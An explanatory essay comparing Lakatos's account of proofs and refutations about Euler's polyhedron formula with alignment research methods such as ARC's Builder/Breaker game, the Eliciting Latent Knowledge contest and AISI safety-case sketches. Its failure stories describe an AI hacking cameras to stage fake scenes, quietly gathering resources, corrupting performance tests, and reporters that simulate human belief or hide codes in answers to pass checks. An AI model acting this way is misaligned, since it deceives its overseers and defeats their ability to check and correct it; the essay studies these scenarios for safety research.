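# Limits of mathematical proof and refutation as a model for informal AI alignment proposals

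## How did counterexamples improve Euler's claim about polyhedra?

An alignment proposal is a description of how to build or train an AI system, together with a claim that the system will do roughly what its operators want. For example, a researcher might propose having people rate a system's answers and training it to earn high ratings, and claim that it will then give honest answers. Such proposals are usually meant for systems more capable than any that designers can yet test, so much of the criticism takes place on paper. One researcher proposes a scheme, and another looks for a way the AI could turn out badly even if everyone follows it. One version of the method calls these roles Builder and Breaker. In the example, the system might learn to give answers that raters like instead of honest ones. The proposer then repairs the scheme, and the search starts again. Mathematicians have long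 treated conjectures in much the same way, and the comparison is useful because they have a good record of improving them. The classic account of this process is by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, and it concerns a formula about solids with flat faces.

### The formula and Cauchy's proof

Lakatos fled Hungary in 1956, when Soviet tanks put down the uprising, and made his career in Britain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). He wrote the history of Euler's formula as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters argue and the footnotes give the real events. The first instalment is *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963).

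Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron, where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Euler noticed the pattern in 1750, checked it on prisms, pyramids and other solids, and declared that there could be no doubt it held for any solid, although he admitted that he had no strict proof.

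The teacher's proof goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published it in 1811. The teacher imagines the surface of the polyhedron as thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but the numbers of corners (V) and edges (E) stay the same, and the number of faces (F) drops by one. The formula therefore holds for the solid exactly when V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, the network has 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

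The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel in the sum. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, so the sum becomes 8 − 17 + 10, which is still 1.

We then remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. In both cases, V − E + F stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Since no step changed the total, it was also 1 for the original flat network, and therefore 2 for the solid.

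Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought that this proof settled the matter. In Lakatos's classroom dialogue, three pupils soon ask whether every polyhedron flattens out once it has lost a face, whether every new diagonal makes a new face, and whether the triangles always come off in one of the two ways described. The teacher is not sure of any of these claims. Lakatos still calls the argument a proof, but he redefines a proof as a thought-experiment that suggests "a decomposition of the original conjecture into subconjectures or lemmas", which are the smaller claims on which the proof rests. The decomposition also ties the conjecture to another body of knowledge, in this case the theory of rubber sheets.

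Under this definition, a person can prove a false conjecture. The proof is still useful because it gives critics more claims to test. Before Cauchy's proof, a critic could only check Euler's formula against unusual solids. The proof added three claims, about stretching, dividing and removing, that a critic could attack separately.

### Breaking a step, and breaking the claim

The pupil Gamma doubts the third lemma. The teacher replies that "suspicion is not criticism" and asks for a counterexample. Gamma removes a triangle from the middle of the cube's flattened and triangulated network. This takes away one face but no edges or corners, so corners minus edges plus faces is now 8 − 17 + 9 = 0 instead of 1, and the lemma is false. But the cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so this doesn't refute the conjecture. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, meaning one that refutes a lemma without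 necessarily refuting the main claim, whereas a global counterexample refutes the main claim.

The teacher repairs the lemma by adding one word, so that he now removes only *boundary* triangles, those on the outer rim. Gamma responds by removing the cube's ten triangles in a carefully chosen order. The eighth is on the boundary when he reaches it, but removing it takes away two edges and no corner, leaving two separate triangles for which V − E + F = 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The teacher retreats again, now claiming only that *some* order of removal keeps the total constant down to the last triangle. Another pupil, Kappa, complains with some justification that the proof used to give a procedure and now only asserts that a suitable order exists. The revised lemma is harder to refute, but it is also less obviously true and less useful to anyone trying to carry out the procedure. Cauchy had assumed that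 the next triangle could always be found without trouble, and Lakatos connects this with Cauchy's inability to imagine a polyhedron that was not topologically a sphere.

A solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it, whose inner and outer surfaces don't touch, has twice the corners, edges and faces of an ordinary cube. This gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, not the 2 required by Euler's formula. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample a year or so after Cauchy's proof appeared. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, which contained translucent crystals with opaque crystals inside them. The hollow cube is a global counterexample because it refutes the formula, and a local one because it also refutes the first lemma of Cauchy's proof, that a polyhedron can be flattened after one face is removed. Removing a face from either surface of the hollow cube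 leaves the other surface closed, so it still can't be flattened.

Lhuilier described other exceptions in the same paper, but he missed one that Hessel published in 1832: two tetrahedra joined along one edge. Each tetrahedron has 4 corners, 6 edges and 4 faces. Because the two share an edge and the corners at its ends, the combined solid has 6 corners, 11 edges and 8 faces. Corners minus edges plus faces is therefore 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.

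### Four answers to the hollow cube

Gamma's own reaction is to surrender. One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, so Gamma thinks the class should abandon the formula and its proof and try something new. Gamma is right that the formula is refuted, but surrender leaves unexplained why it holds for cubes, prisms and pyramids. It also ignores a clue, since the hollow cube's total of 4 is 2 for each of its two surfaces. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, makes the general point that a counterexample of this kind may lead mathematicians to a wider formula that gives the right total for both awkward and ordinary shapes.

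Delta, the conservative of the class, rejects the counterexample, calling the hollow cube a monster rather than a polyhedron. Gamma had assumed that a polyhedron is a *solid* with polygonal faces, but Delta defines it as a *surface* made of polygons. Under that definition, the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each obeys the formula. Saving a claim by redefining its terms to exclude a counterexample is called monster-barring. Ernest de Jonquières used it against the same example before the French Academy in 1890.

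The twin tetrahedra form a single connected surface, so Delta must add the condition that exactly two polygons meet at every edge (four meet at the shared one). A picture frame, a ring-shaped block with a tunnel through it, meets that condition but gives V − E + F = 0. Delta then adds a condition about the cross-sections that planes cut through the solid. According to a footnote, this condition also excludes some dented but sphere-like polyhedra that satisfy the formula. One pupil jokingly suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, but Lakatos found that a nineteenth-century author, Baltzer, had proposed nearly the same definition. Such a definition makes the formula impossible to refute, but the formula then gives no information about solids.

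Beta, a more reasonable pupil, grants that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and that the formula fails for it. He restricts the claim to polyhedra *without cavities*. Lakatos calls this exception-barring, which means saving a claim by restricting it to cases believed to be safe. The picture frame then forces Beta to add "without tunnels", and the twin tetrahedra "without multiple structure". Each clause rules out the latest counterexample, but nothing in the procedure indicates how many more there will be. Beta therefore restricts the claim much further, to convex polyhedra, the ones with no dents or holes. This excludes the hollow cube, but it also excludes an L-shaped block, which has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces and satisfies the formula. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, attributes both problems to the fact that the exception-barrer chooses the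 restriction by looking at the counterexample and never goes back to the proof.

In the dialogue, the teacher goes back to the proof and asks which lemma the picture frame breaks. It is the flattening lemma, so he adds it to the claim as a condition, a method called lemma-incorporation. The conjecture becomes that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that can be stretched flat after removing a face. The same reasoning covers the hollow cube, which fails the condition and so is no longer a counterexample. The revised claim again includes the L-shaped block.

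There are three reasons to prefer the teacher's method. First, it covers more cases than the one that prompted it. The teacher derived his condition from the picture frame alone, which can be inflated into a ring but never a ball, yet the condition also excludes the hollow cube and the twin tetrahedra (cutting a face from one leaves the other closed). Beta needed a separate clause for each of the three shapes and couldn't write it until he had seen the shape. Second, the teacher's condition explains why the formula fails, because it identifies the step where the proof breaks down. Third, the teacher had to take the proof apart to state the condition, and doing so reveals other weak points even if nobody has yet found a solid for which those steps fail. Lakatos argues more broadly that proving and refuting are parts of one activity, since a counterexample reveals that something in the proof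 is wrong and the proof shows which features of the counterexample matter.

The method has no natural stopping place. A small cube placed in the middle of a large cube's upper face makes a solid that still flattens, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Here the second lemma fails, because the large cube's upper face has become a square ring, and a diagonal drawn from its inner to its outer rim does not cut it in two. So the teacher adds a second condition, that any diagonal must divide its face. Gamma then brings in a cylinder, which contradicts the improved claim without violating any lemma on the list. It has three faces (top, bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no corners, and 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It flattens once the bottom is removed, and since a face without corners has no diagonals, it is trivially true that all of them divide it.

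Alpha, another pupil, protests that everybody had tacitly assumed that there were diagonals to draw. His classmates point out that Delta used to talk about his definitions in the same way. The dialogue's answer is to state the missing lemma openly, as a new assumption that the cylinder has exposed, instead of pretending that it was there all along. This is a difference of candour as much as of logic, and it does not settle when a class may fairly refuse to count a cylinder as a polyhedron. Currie looked for a rule to separate fruitful from merely vexatious ways of stretching a concept, and concluded that there is probably no general rule beyond saying that the fruitful ones lead to interesting new conjectures.

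### How much can one episode support?

Lakatos used this one formula to support the claim that informal mathematics in general grows as people improve their guesses through speculation and criticism. Readers objected early on that polyhedra are a special case, since anyone can build the counterexamples out of cardboard.

The best-known critic is the logician Solomon Feferman. In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (Feferman, 1981), he praised Lakatos's dialogue as a tour de force but complained that its author "plays only one tune on a single instrument". By Feferman's count, Lakatos had worked out two cases in any detail, Euler's formula and a theorem of Cauchy's about infinite series. The second had appeared only in the posthumous book *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos, 1976). Its editors, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who had been Lakatos's friends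 and pupils, wrote in the preface that the added material should allay the doubt about whether his account applied beyond polyhedra.

It is a fair test, because nobody can hold this counterexample in the hand. Cauchy stated in 1821 that if infinitely many continuous functions add up, at every point x, to a definite value f(x), then f is continuous as well. But a series that Joseph Fourier had given in 1807,

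sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …,

has continuous terms and a sum whose graph jumps. Niels Henrik Abel pointed this out in 1826 and retreated to a class of functions for which he could be certain of his results, as Beta had retreated to convex solids. Only in 1847 did Philipp Seidel go back to the proof. Write sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms. Cauchy's argument rests on the inequality

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|.

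To show that f(y) is within a small distance ε of f(x) when y is close to x, one makes each of the three terms on the right smaller than ε/3. The middle term is easy because sₙ is continuous. The outer two require a large n, but the proof has a gap because how large n must be at y may depend on y, which can vary. The proof works if a single n is large enough for all points at once, a condition now called uniform convergence. Fourier's series does not meet this condition, and the theorem is true once the condition is added. Seidel identified the lemma that the counterexample violated and added it to the theorem as a condition.

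This is a good but incomplete reply to the charge of narrowness. Feferman himself thought the series illustrated the method more clearly than the polyhedra did. But according to the editors, Lakatos had held the chapter back because he thought its history needed more work. Lakatos later wrote a different account of the same events, in which Cauchy was still reasoning about infinitely small quantities and his theorem, understood that way, was correct. If that account were right, the second case would contain no refutation. Feferman, though a critic of Lakatos, did not believe the later account, so he ended up with more confidence in the second example than Lakatos had.

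Two cases are a small sample, and Feferman listed several things they leave out. Mathematicians accepted imaginary numbers and developed linear algebra and group theory without responding to a specific counterexample. In number theory, he argued, criticizing proofs has never required mathematicians to criticize the concept of a whole number. Lakatos's conjectures also all take the form "every A is a B", while mathematicians care just as much about claims that something exists, such as the claim that one can construct a regular 17-sided polygon with ruler and compass. Alignment proposals can involve both kinds of claim. The claim that a given training scheme works in every situation has Lakatos's form, so one situation where the scheme fails refutes it. But no number of failed schemes would refute the claim that some safe scheme exists.

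Feferman also held that ordinary logic can describe what the teacher does. Let A(x) mean "x is a polyhedron" and B(x) mean "V − E + F = 2 for x". The conjecture is ∀x[A(x) → B(x)], or every A is a B. The proof supplies properties A₁, …, Aₙ. Its lemmas are the claims that every polyhedron has each of these properties, and the rest of the argument is the claim that anything with all of them satisfies B. The hollow cube is an A but not a B, so either it lacks one of the properties or the list is incomplete. Lemma-incorporation replaces A with a narrower condition A\*, "A and also the property in question". The translation is accurate and shows that little of the method is mysterious, but it doesn't show how anyone finds the property, which took Seidel and his predecessors twenty-six years.

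The more promising defence gives up some of the historical claim and treats Lakatos's rules as advice. Currie, whose review is broadly sympathetic, asked how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss had managed before the 1840s, when by Lakatos's own dating the method first appeared, and found no answer in the book. He thought that Lakatos had relied too heavily on the agreement between his rules and history, and should have defended the rules on their merits. Advice does not need a large sample of episodes behind it if we can see why it works, and the hollow cube shows why looking for the broken lemma gives a better condition than describing the monster does. But a single episode cannot establish how often a field will need that advice. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), an online essay, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the polyhedra that satisfy the formula, the ones equivalent to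 a sphere, turned out to be a class worth singling out, but doubts that proofs and refutations generally bring about such changes in classification. Paolo Mancosu, introducing the 2015 edition of the book, expected scholars to go on disagreeing about how far its cases generalise.

The last of Feferman's ten complaints was that nothing in Lakatos's method is specific to mathematics. Replacing "proof" with "more or less convincing argument" would turn his logic of mathematical discovery into a logic of rational discovery in general. This is a fault in a philosophy of mathematics, but it is closer to an encouragement for someone who hopes to use the method on arguments about AI systems. Feferman added, though, that such a general logic could account for only a few broad features of how mathematics has actually grown.

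## How are alignment proposals tested by counterexample?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, uses a method that resembles the one in Lakatos's classroom. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm for training an AI without this result and thinking of a failure story, a plausible course of events in which people follow the algorithm and the AI still turns out egregiously misaligned.

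### Proposing an algorithm and telling a story against it

Christiano's benchmark is an ordinary training method with no protection against misalignment. A safer method has to perform about as well for about the same cost, because otherwise someone will have a strong incentive to use the unsafe one. He rejects a method if he can tell a story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

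He first looks for a story that defeats a whole family of algorithms at once. If he can't find one, he makes the algorithm more specific, so that it is easier to attack. If he finds one, he makes the story more specific, to see whether it still makes sense. When a story holds up, he goes back to designing algorithms, with one more difficulty to handle. When he runs out of algorithms, he rechecks the stories for contradictions, and he may add an assumption about the world that excludes some of them. He would count it as success to find either a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, which he would then build and test, or a general account, put together from the stories, of why the problem might be impossible.

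His first example is an AI that observes the world through cameras and controls some machinery. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch these predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Once the AI is in use, it searches for a plan whose predicted video would earn a high rating.

In the failure story, the video model comes to represent the world better than the raters understand it. Some plans gain influence through steps that the model captures but no rater could see or follow. The AI could use that influence to hack the cameras and show an invented scene, which may look much better than any future it could bring about. The search therefore selects a plan that quietly gathers resources and stages the scene. This happens without any malfunction, because the raters rated what they saw and the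 search found the plan with the highest predicted rating.

Christiano then adds details to the story, each of which could reveal that it is incoherent. The AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its task were to design a computing cluster, it could corrupt the tests developers use to estimate the cluster's performance.

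In 2021, Christiano thought something like this story would probably happen eventually, though he was far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew about the world. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that evidence from the last few years had made a related failure look more likely, in which developers penalise bad behaviour and the models keep seeking reward but try harder to avoid the penalty.

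Christiano found an inconsistency in one of his own counterexamples. It was a story about imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also lets them predict the data. In the story, the AI models the world atom by atom and reads the data off a simulated copy of the computer that stores them. Facts about how the atoms make up people and objects would lengthen the model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out, and people can't use the result to tell whether anyone has hacked a camera. The story was inconsistent because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes the computer itself, and Christiano allowed himself "a temporary sigh of relief". He then noticed that any model built from concepts that people lack causes the same problem, so the story still worked as a counterexample without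 the atoms.

A critic who tests an alignment proposal with a failure story may have to defend that counterexample before using it, because the story describes a machine that nobody has built. The pupils in Lakatos's classroom didn't have to do this, since anyone who doubted the hollow cube could build one and count its corners.

### A diamond, a camera and two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made the hacked camera a separate research problem. They imagine a diamond in a vault that has a camera and machinery so complicated that only an AI can operate it. A model called the predictor takes the start of the camera's video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video people like.

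Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look fine. The predictor could forecast that video only by somehow taking the tampering into account, so it must contain that information. This information is called latent knowledge. The goal is to extract it by training a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

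The obvious way to train the reporter is to give it cases so simple that people are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the AI's actions become too complicated for people to follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well on those simple cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every position (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

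The translator's answer, T(z), depends on the predictor's internal state z, while the simulator's answer, H(v), depends on the actions and video v. In every training case the person knows what happened, so T(z) and H(v) are both correct. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the ones people supplied, and both reporters have the same loss on these cases. Their answers differ only when people can't detect the tampering. If the diamond is gone but still appears on camera, and the question is whether it is there, T(z) is "no" and H(v) is "yes". People can't add such cases to the training data because they wouldn't know how to label them. When a person mislabels a training case, the simulator reproduces the mistake and so gets a lower loss than the translator.

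### Builder and Breaker take turns

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents its research as a game between Builder and Breaker. Builder proposes a training strategy. Breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside, and Builder explains what a good reporter would do there. Breaker then describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. Builder can dispute the scenario and ask for details until a contradiction appears. If none does, Builder needs a new strategy.

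In their main test case, both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities showing how each depends on others. The authors don't expect real systems to be this simple, but under their rules a strategy that fails in this case counts as a failure, however unlikely the case is. Training on easy questions fails in the first round, where the counterexample is the human simulator.

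Builder's next idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers during training, so Builder has dealt with the original human simulator.

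Breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer who considers all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator and goes wrong only when the AI uses an attack that people couldn't have thought of, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

Builder then tries to improve what people understand, using AI assistants that do scientific research and explain the results. For the sake of argument, the assistants are assumed to be honest and to work as well as they can. Breaker objects that gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, may need less compute to pick up some kinds of knowledge than research that people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than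 one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the assistants are limited to a similar amount of compute, the AI may still know things that people don't.

To close that gap, Builder uses imitative generalisation to search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. Breaker points out that the best picture for making predictions might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could then label only the video.

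So far, Builder has behaved rather like Beta, the pupil who added a clause for each new solid. Each change to the data defeats the latest bad reporter, and Breaker responds with one that simulates a better-informed human. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then does something closer to what the teacher did with the picture frame. It observes that all these strategies judge a reporter only by its answers, and concludes that Builder also needs to look at how the reporter arrives at them.

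The simplest way to do this is to penalise complicated reporters. Training then minimises

L(R) + λC(R),

where L(R) is the loss of a reporter R, C(R) measures its complexity and λ sets the size of the penalty. Since the translator and the simulator have the same loss, training favours whichever is simpler. Builder expects this to be the translator, because the simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, while the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows. Breaker therefore only has to imagine a large enough predictor. The authors admit that their illustration of this, a predictor with ever more layers of physics between its concepts and ours, isn't very realistic.

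Penalising computing time is harder for Breaker to counter. The predictor has already worked out what happens in the vault, and the translator can reuse that work, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video again. Breaker answers that the simulator may need little computation to do the reasoning in the training cases. Christiano and colleagues weren't convinced that this settled the matter, and left open the possibility that a clever set of training cases would give the translator the advantage.

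Builder also proposes to penalise reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator needs to know only what happened to the diamond, which the predictor should work out before it produces the final video. Breaker replies with a story about a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that predicts human belief can therefore finish earlier than the translator, and the penalty favours the wrong reporter. This is a good counterexample by Lakatos's standards because it identifies the failed assumption that the facts are always settled before people's beliefs about them.

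### A prize for beating the counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest in February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

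A prize meant that the judges thought the proposal overcame every counterexample ARC had published so far, not that it solved the problem. To beat a prizewinner, Breaker had to assume something new and unfavourable about the world. The judges sorted about 90% of the entries into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them.

Several entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answers for the same video, even if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video and describe it, so its answers would vary without being true. The best entries of this kind received only an honourable mention because such a reporter was easy to build under assumptions ARC had published.

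Another popular idea was to reward answers that help a second AI, for example by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter can defeat this by hiding a code in the phrasing of its answers. Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. Breaker's counterexample then needed the reporter to hide the code in facts that can't be determined from the video, such as events on the far side of the moon. The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave these entries prizes.

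A more inventive group of entries began with a thief who puts a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera. In successive attempts, the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Entrants therefore proposed penalising such jumps. Breaker replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change its internal state only slightly but describe a very different world, so the translator's answers would jump too.

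In many families, Breaker relied on the same basic scenario, in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. The simulator can then use the spare computing power to disguise itself, by adding random variation, using a hidden code or scrambling itself so that no test for human-like reasoning would recognise it. Reusing this scenario made it possible to deal with 197 proposals quickly, but many of the refutations would all fail if someone showed that its assumption about relative complexity was false.

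ARC was surprised by how many entrants had thought of approaches it had already considered. This might mean that ARC had covered most of the promising ideas, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of entries, because all the entrants had started from the same report.

The judges, who had also written the counterexamples, said they had made many fuzzy judgement calls. In the comments, one entrant argued that a listed counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. In reply, the judges' side restated the proposal in symbols, showed how a bad reporter could pass it, and conceded that they might have misunderstood. The entrant then wrote a more exact version and corrected a mistake in the original. The exchange clarified the proposal but didn't settle whether it worked.

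In the same discussion, Xu estimated perhaps a one-in-three chance of a complete solution. After about nine months, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not found any fundamental obstacle.

### Demski's cooperative version

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) that it is more fruitful to see Builder and Breaker as partners than as opponents, which is how a contest with prizes makes them look. Both are trying to work out which plans could prevent a catastrophe. Roughly, Breaker is responsible for not accepting a bad plan, and Builder for not giving up on a good one.

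Breaker should therefore look for the most informative objection, one that rules out as many similar plans as possible. Demski thought that the game naturally moves from informal plans and objections to more precise ones. If Breaker later has only fiddly technical complaints left, this is a good sign, because the informal plan looks sound and the players now need to state it more exactly. Even a Breaker who vaguely senses that the whole plan is doomed can make slow progress by finding technical faults in one version after another.

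Demski also warned against treating Breaker's objections as forecasts. He argued that reward signals can't rule out wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, because they fit both the lesson the trainers intended and the lesson "get good feedback by any means". The human simulator is another instance of this problem. Alignment researchers often discuss wireheading, so a newcomer might wrongly conclude that they expect every AI trained with rewards to do it. A plan that depended on AIs wireheading would be just as open to objection, since Breaker would then ask what happens if they don't.

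A commenter objected that the game pushes researchers to accept one speculative danger after another until they are working in a small and strange corner of the field. Suppose developers start with a model trained to imitate people and reward it for approaching a diamond. Whether it learns to value diamonds or the reward process depends on details of training that experiments could investigate. The commenter feared that players would instead conclude that this kind of training can't work. Demski replied that Builder is free to make the commenter's argument, and that players should return to abandoned ideas when they get stuck elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the rules, but Builder's argument would be about what is likely, so it has little force in the version ARC played, where even an improbable counterexample counts.

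### Which moves did Lakatos describe?

Demski gave Breaker two jobs, and both have a counterpart in the history of Euler's formula. The first is to challenge an assumption in Builder's argument by describing a plausible case where it is false. This is a local counterexample, like the triangle that Gamma removed from the middle of the flattened cube. The second is to find a case that satisfies all the stated assumptions and still ends badly. The cylinder was a similar counterexample to the teacher's improved theorem. For both the proposal and the theorem, the remedy is to find the assumption that everyone had made without stating it.

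If Christiano adds an assumption about the world, he is using one of two responses from the dialogue. If he picks the assumption only because it excludes a troublesome story, he is exception-barring, as Beta was. If he first finds the step in the argument that the story breaks and makes that step an explicit condition, he is using lemma-incorporation. He asks for something close to lemma-incorporation when he says researchers should explain why an unrealistic feature of a story excuses the failure.

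ARC also has a rule for avoiding arguments like the one over whether a hollow cube is a polyhedron. Breaker must show that the AI understood the question, that its answer was clearly wrong, and that it "knew" the answer was wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake counts as robbery, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, so ARC leaves it out. The rule limits Breaker to counterexamples that Builder can't dismiss by redefining a word, the way Delta barred monsters to protect a theorem.

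The most common move in the game is for Builder to change the algorithm after a counterexample succeeds, which has no equivalent in Lakatos. The teacher could revise his claim about polyhedra or his proof of it, but he couldn't redesign the picture frame so that the formula held. Being able to change the object that the claim is about gives Builder far more room to recover, but it also makes progress harder to measure, because the new algorithm may have problems that the old one didn't. Breaker also defeated the AI research assistants by arguing that they might be too expensive, which would not be grounds for refuting a theorem about polyhedra.

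### The method in 2025 and 2026

A November 2025 post with advice for researchers on the hardest problems in alignment still links to Demski's essay. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He used a failure story to justify the organisation's current work, which looks for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, though he didn't mention Builder and Breaker. He argued in *Returning to ARC* that existing safety methods might all break down together if capable models learn to pursue whatever training rewards and people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. He now gives the story a probability, guessing a 20–30% chance of such a breakdown before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

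The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a related method without the two roles. In its 2025 research agenda, it proposed turning alignment proposals into sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looking for gaps in them. It hopes to then give those gaps to specialists in fields such as complexity theory and game theory, many of whom don't currently work on alignment.

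Its first sketch concerns debate, a proposal to train AI systems by having them argue against each other in a game that honest answers are supposed to win. A developer would have to defend four claims: that training has taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers when they play it well, that their behaviour stays similar after deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

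This is closer to Cauchy's proof than anything in the diamond example, because a critic can attack one of the four claims without describing a scenario in which everything goes wrong. For instance, if the system's behaviour might change after deployment, the team suggests continuing to train it while it is in use. The team accepts that this would not make the system perfectly honest, and that another remedy is needed where a single dishonest answer could do serious harm.

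## Can the method work without a proof or a fixed domain?

The AI Security Institute's debate sketch lists four claims, so a critic can attack them one at a time. Most alignment proposals have no such list, and they tend not to specify which AI systems they cover or what would count as "aligned". Lakatos's class, by contrast, had a proof to work on and what at first seemed to be a definite set of objects it applied to.

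### What a proposal loses without a list of steps

The proposal discussed earlier is to have people rate a system's answers and train it to earn high ratings, with the claim that it will then answer honestly. A critic describes an AI that hacks a camera and gives the false answer that the raters expect. If the proposer never said why the training should produce honesty, they can only give up or add the clause "except when someone has hacked a camera". When the next critic mentions forged documents, the proposer has to extend the clause.

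Now suppose the proposer had written out an argument:

1. Raters can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one.
2. Honest answers therefore earn the highest ratings.
3. Training produces a system whose answers earn the highest ratings.
4. The system answers in the same way once it is in use.

The hacked camera shows that the first step can fail. If the proposer adds that step to the claim as a condition, the claim becomes "the system answers honestly whenever raters could recognise a dishonest answer". The proposer could not have found this condition by studying cameras. The new claim excludes the case of the forged documents before anyone mentions it, and still covers the simple questions for which the scheme may work.

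Sometimes a counterexample satisfies every stated step of an argument but the conclusion still fails, as with the cylinder. Currie observes that the argument must then rely on a hidden lemma, which the counterexample also refutes and which should be added to the theorem as a condition. That inference holds only if the argument is deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. Arguments about AI systems are usually looser. If the first step said only that raters catch 99% of dishonest answers, a critic could find one they missed without refuting any premise, stated or hidden.

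In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski says that a Builder who wants a probable conclusion has to argue in probabilities. If Builder thinks a counterexample is unlikely, Builder has to list the assumption that makes it unlikely, and Breaker can then attack that assumption. Breaker can also argue that one far-fetched story suggests many similar ones, which together are too likely to dismiss.

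### What would make the list good enough?

Demski calls a plan robust if the argument for it meets five criteria. The assumptions must be clearly stated, as few as possible, and each as plausible as possible. Each step of the reasoning must be sound, and the conclusion must be a meaningful guarantee of safety.

The number of assumptions matters because any of them could be wrong. Four independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only about a 66% chance of all being true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). But a proposer could cheat by replacing all four with "the training works as intended", which shortens the list but gives a critic nothing to examine. The last criterion rules out Baltzer's trick of making the claim true by definition.

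In a footnote, Demski suggests counting how many assumptions could fail without undermining the case for safety. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds. If each assumption is 90% likely and they are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one argument holds, compared with 81% for a single argument that needs two assumptions. This redundancy would not have helped Lakatos's teacher, because the hollow cube would still have been an exception to Euler's formula even if he had a second proof. Demski warns that people can inflate the count by accepting weak arguments, and thinks the field would be lucky to have even one adequate argument with no room for a false assumption.

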